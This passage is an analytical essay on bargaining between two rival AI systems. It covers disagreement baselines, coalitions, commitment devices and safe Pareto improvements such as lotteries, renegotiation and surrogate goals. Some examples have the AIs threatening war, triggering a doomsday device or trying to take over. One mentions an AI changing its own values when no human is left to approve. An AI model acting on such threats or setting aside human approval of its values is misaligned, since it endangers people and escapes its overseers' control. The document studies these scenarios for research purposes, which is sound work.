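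But A doesn't have to fight them all. If it attacks one neighbour and the others stay out, the two fight over 40 units, and the war is worth 0.8 × 40 − 10 = 22 to A, a gain of 2 on average. If A wins, it will stop there, because it will hold 40 and a second war would be worth only 38. The others could protect the neighbour by refusing to trade with an aggressor, if their trade is worth more than 2 to A. They would also have to stop one another from quietly continuing to trade with A, which is the free riding that Koons's remedy addresses.

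Weaker parties could instead combine against a strong one. Koons imagines two productive but weak people who would be better off without a third, who is strong but unproductive. By joining forces, the two can insist on a peaceful baseline. Koons thinks this limits what the strong person can claim, because the two won't accept less than they would get by excluding her. But he does not think it justifies the peaceful baseline itself.

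Coalitions can also create an advantage that no single member had. In another of Koons's examples, three people bargaining separately would settle on 2 each. If two of them first form a bloc that could produce 1 for each member on its own, the same bargaining rule gives the members 3 each and the outsider 1.5. Koons suggests that members might give up this advantage if they feared a later coalition would exclude them. He grants that this may not persuade a group that expects to stay dominant.

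### Fairness as a coordination problem

Exclusion also requires agreement on what is fair. Koons treats the choice between standards of fairness as a coordination problem. In his example, two people get 3 and 2 if they both adopt one standard, 2 and 3 if they both adopt the other, and nothing if they adopt different ones, so each would rather accept the less favourable standard than fail to coordinate. Koons expects people to settle on a standard that stands out, often because it is simple or they have used it before.

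A has reason to coordinate only on standards that give it at least 70, because it gets 70 if coordination fails. An even split is simple and stands out, even though A and B have no shared history of bargaining. That would be a good reason for A to accept it if failure left A with nothing.

Koons also examines an argument that everyone should prefer a peaceful baseline to one based on conflict. If people measure their gains from what they would get in a conflict, each has a reason to prey on the other beforehand. In his example, a lone predator gets 4 and its victim 1, so both become predators and get 2 each. If they measure from a peaceful baseline, predation doesn't improve anyone's position, and both get 3 by leaving each other alone.

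Koons replies that a baseline can reward strength without rewarding preparations for war. The parties can imagine a conflict in which nobody has invested in weapons or defences, but everyone keeps their natural talents and vulnerabilities. Suppose A would have a 65% chance of beating B in such a conflict, with the same costs as before. The fallbacks would be 55 for A and 25 for B, and A would get 65. Neither party could improve its share by building weapons.

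This standard would be easier to adopt before anyone has armed. If A already has the weapons that give it an 80% chance of winning, it expects 70 from a war and will refuse 65. The parties would still have to decide which of an AI system's abilities count as native.

A would choose Viminitz's baseline, which is the absence of agreement rather than the absence of interaction, and by that standard A should refuse an even split. But like Buchanan's natural distribution, this baseline rewards whatever A did to become stronger.

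### Agreements that nobody made

It is hard to see why A should be bound now by an agreement it never made, even if it would have accepted the peaceful baseline earlier, perhaps before either system had weapons. Someone who would have bought fire insurance last year if an agent had called does not owe the premium today. An actual agreement would have given A something in return for its concessions, such as protection in case B turned out to be stronger. If A is held to a hypothetical agreement, it has to make those concessions without ever having had that protection.

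The result also depends on which hypothetical agreement the parties consider. Before either system existed, their developers might have agreed on equal shares. After A gained a lead in research but before it built weapons, A might have accepted no less than 65. B can argue for the earlier date and A for the later one, and neither party is obliged to accept either date.

A and B could avoid this problem by making a real commitment early enough. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier relies on people's ability to adopt a lasting disposition to keep fair bargains. A developer might do something similar for an AI system by publishing rules that require it to bargain impartially and letting other developers audit them. But A's developer has a reason to do this only if it is still unsure which system will be stronger or if it gets something in exchange.

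### Refusing to reward threats

B could also commit to never conceding more because of a threat. As long as A believes that B will refuse, this works well against the weapon in the first example, because firing it would leave A worse off.

The same policy fails against a party that prefers war. When A demands 80, B can refuse every time or accept with some probability q, as in the method for discouraging unfair demands described earlier. A's average payoff is then:

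80q + 70(1 − q)

A's expected payoff from making the demand is never below 70, however often B refuses, so A prefers it to an even split. B also loses 10 by refusing, since it gets 10 from a war and 20 from A's terms.

B can still use the policy of refusal to stop A from demanding more than an even share of the gains from avoiding war. Suppose A demands 90. If B accepts just under half the time, A averages slightly less than 80 and would do better to ask for 80. The policy can therefore protect B's share of those gains, but it can't move the disagreement point from war to peace.

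B may not know whether A is bluffing. Suppose a war might cost A 40 instead of 10. At that higher cost, war would be worth only 40 to A, and A would accept an even split. If B insists on 50, it gets 50 if A is bluffing and 10 if A is willing to fight. Conceding gives B 20 either way, so B should insist unless it is more than 75% sure that A would fight. This gives A a reason to look eager for war, and if B wrongly concludes that A is bluffing, they fight even though a settlement would have left both better off.

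### Demands that add up to more than there is

Suppose A measures from war and demands 80, while B measures from a peaceful baseline and demands 50. The demands add up to 130, and if neither lowers its demand, they fight, and A gets 70 and B gets 10. Both would have preferred any split that gave A between 70 and 90. They fail to agree because they use different baselines, even though both know the size of the total and the odds of the war.

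Stastny and colleagues studied this kind of failure in 2021 through experiments with learning agents that disagreed about which norm should govern their cooperation. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* cites their work in arguing that even very capable agents might make incompatible demands. Later work has looked more closely at what AI systems could do by making commitments that others can verify.

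*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes such a bargain in two phases. In the first, each AI can commit to some constraints on how it will bargain, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second begins once each AI knows the complete procedure, or program, that the other has committed to. The programs then output what each AI demands and what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are incompatible, such as 50% and 70%, both AIs carry out their plans for failed talks.

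In this model, the parties help create the disagreement point. B might commit to demanding half before it knows how A will respond if bargaining fails, and A might commit to fighting before it learns of B's demand. An AI might also close its communication channels to show its rival that the rival's early commitment can't influence it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because the rival might do the same.

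A program can respond to the other side's program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Programs could also promise to lower their demands if those demands are incompatible. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival could exploit such a promise by demanding more, which gives each AI a reason to keep an unconditional demand.

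DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is credible and that neither AI has private information, but not that the AIs will correctly predict each other's commitments or settle on an equilibrium. In this model, A and B can therefore fail to agree even when neither lacks trust or information.

### Making failure less costly

If A and B can't agree on a baseline, they may still be able to make disagreement less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a rule, f, for changing the parties' programs. For every possible pair of programs p, it must satisfy:

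U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

Here U gives the payoffs to both parties, so neither may do worse than under the original programs, and at least one must do better for at least one pair of programs. The parties don't need to agree on which division is fair, because the improvement must leave neither worse off whatever they demand.

A simple version replaces the war with a lottery in which each side's odds equal its chance of winning the war. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two parties using such a lottery to assign a disputed territory. In A's case, the lottery gives A an 80% chance of all 100 units, so A averages 80 instead of 70, and B averages 20 instead of 10. Both gain, but B does no better than if it had accepted A's demand. The two sides also have to agree on the odds, and the loser still has to hand over the prize.

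Another method is renegotiation. The parties keep their original demands, but if these clash, they switch to a less harmful outcome that both programs accept. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor's values. Under their original programs, one of them triggers a doomsday device when the talks fail. With renegotiation, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device.

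Under certain conditions, each party has its own reason to adopt renegotiation. The main result is that each is guaranteed to do at least as well as in the efficient outcome it likes least, assuming, among other things, that the parties commit independently and can verify each other's programs. To avoid rewarding a stubborn opponent, each party can offer only improvements that leave the opponent no better off than the opponent's guaranteed minimum.

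This guarantee could prevent a war that leaves both sides worse off than surrender. It doesn't help with A's war, which gives A 70 units and B 10, because the efficient outcome B likes least gives B 0. They could still agree to a lottery or some other improvement, but the result does not ensure that they will.

A third method is to redirect threats with a surrogate goal. B could start to care about something it previously had no use for, such as a stockpile of marbles, and respond to threats against the marbles exactly as it would to threats against living creatures. If the marbles were easier to destroy, A would prefer to threaten them, and no creatures would die if A carried out its threat. A could still demand 75 in the first weapon example, so the surrogate goal would reduce the harm from the threat but not A's gain from making it. The surrogate goal also wouldn't stop A from going to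 war over the 100 units, since A wants the units themselves.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a ban on changing an AI's values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human was left to ask. The group also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

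Making failure to agree less harmful can also encourage higher demands. Without the lottery, A would accept as little as 70 to avoid a war, so B could hope for up to 30. If failure leads to the lottery instead, A has no reason to accept less than 80, so B can hope for only 20. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to take part only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more, but has not settled how they could check this. If B thinks A would settle for 70 when faced with a real war, B may do better to refuse the lottery.
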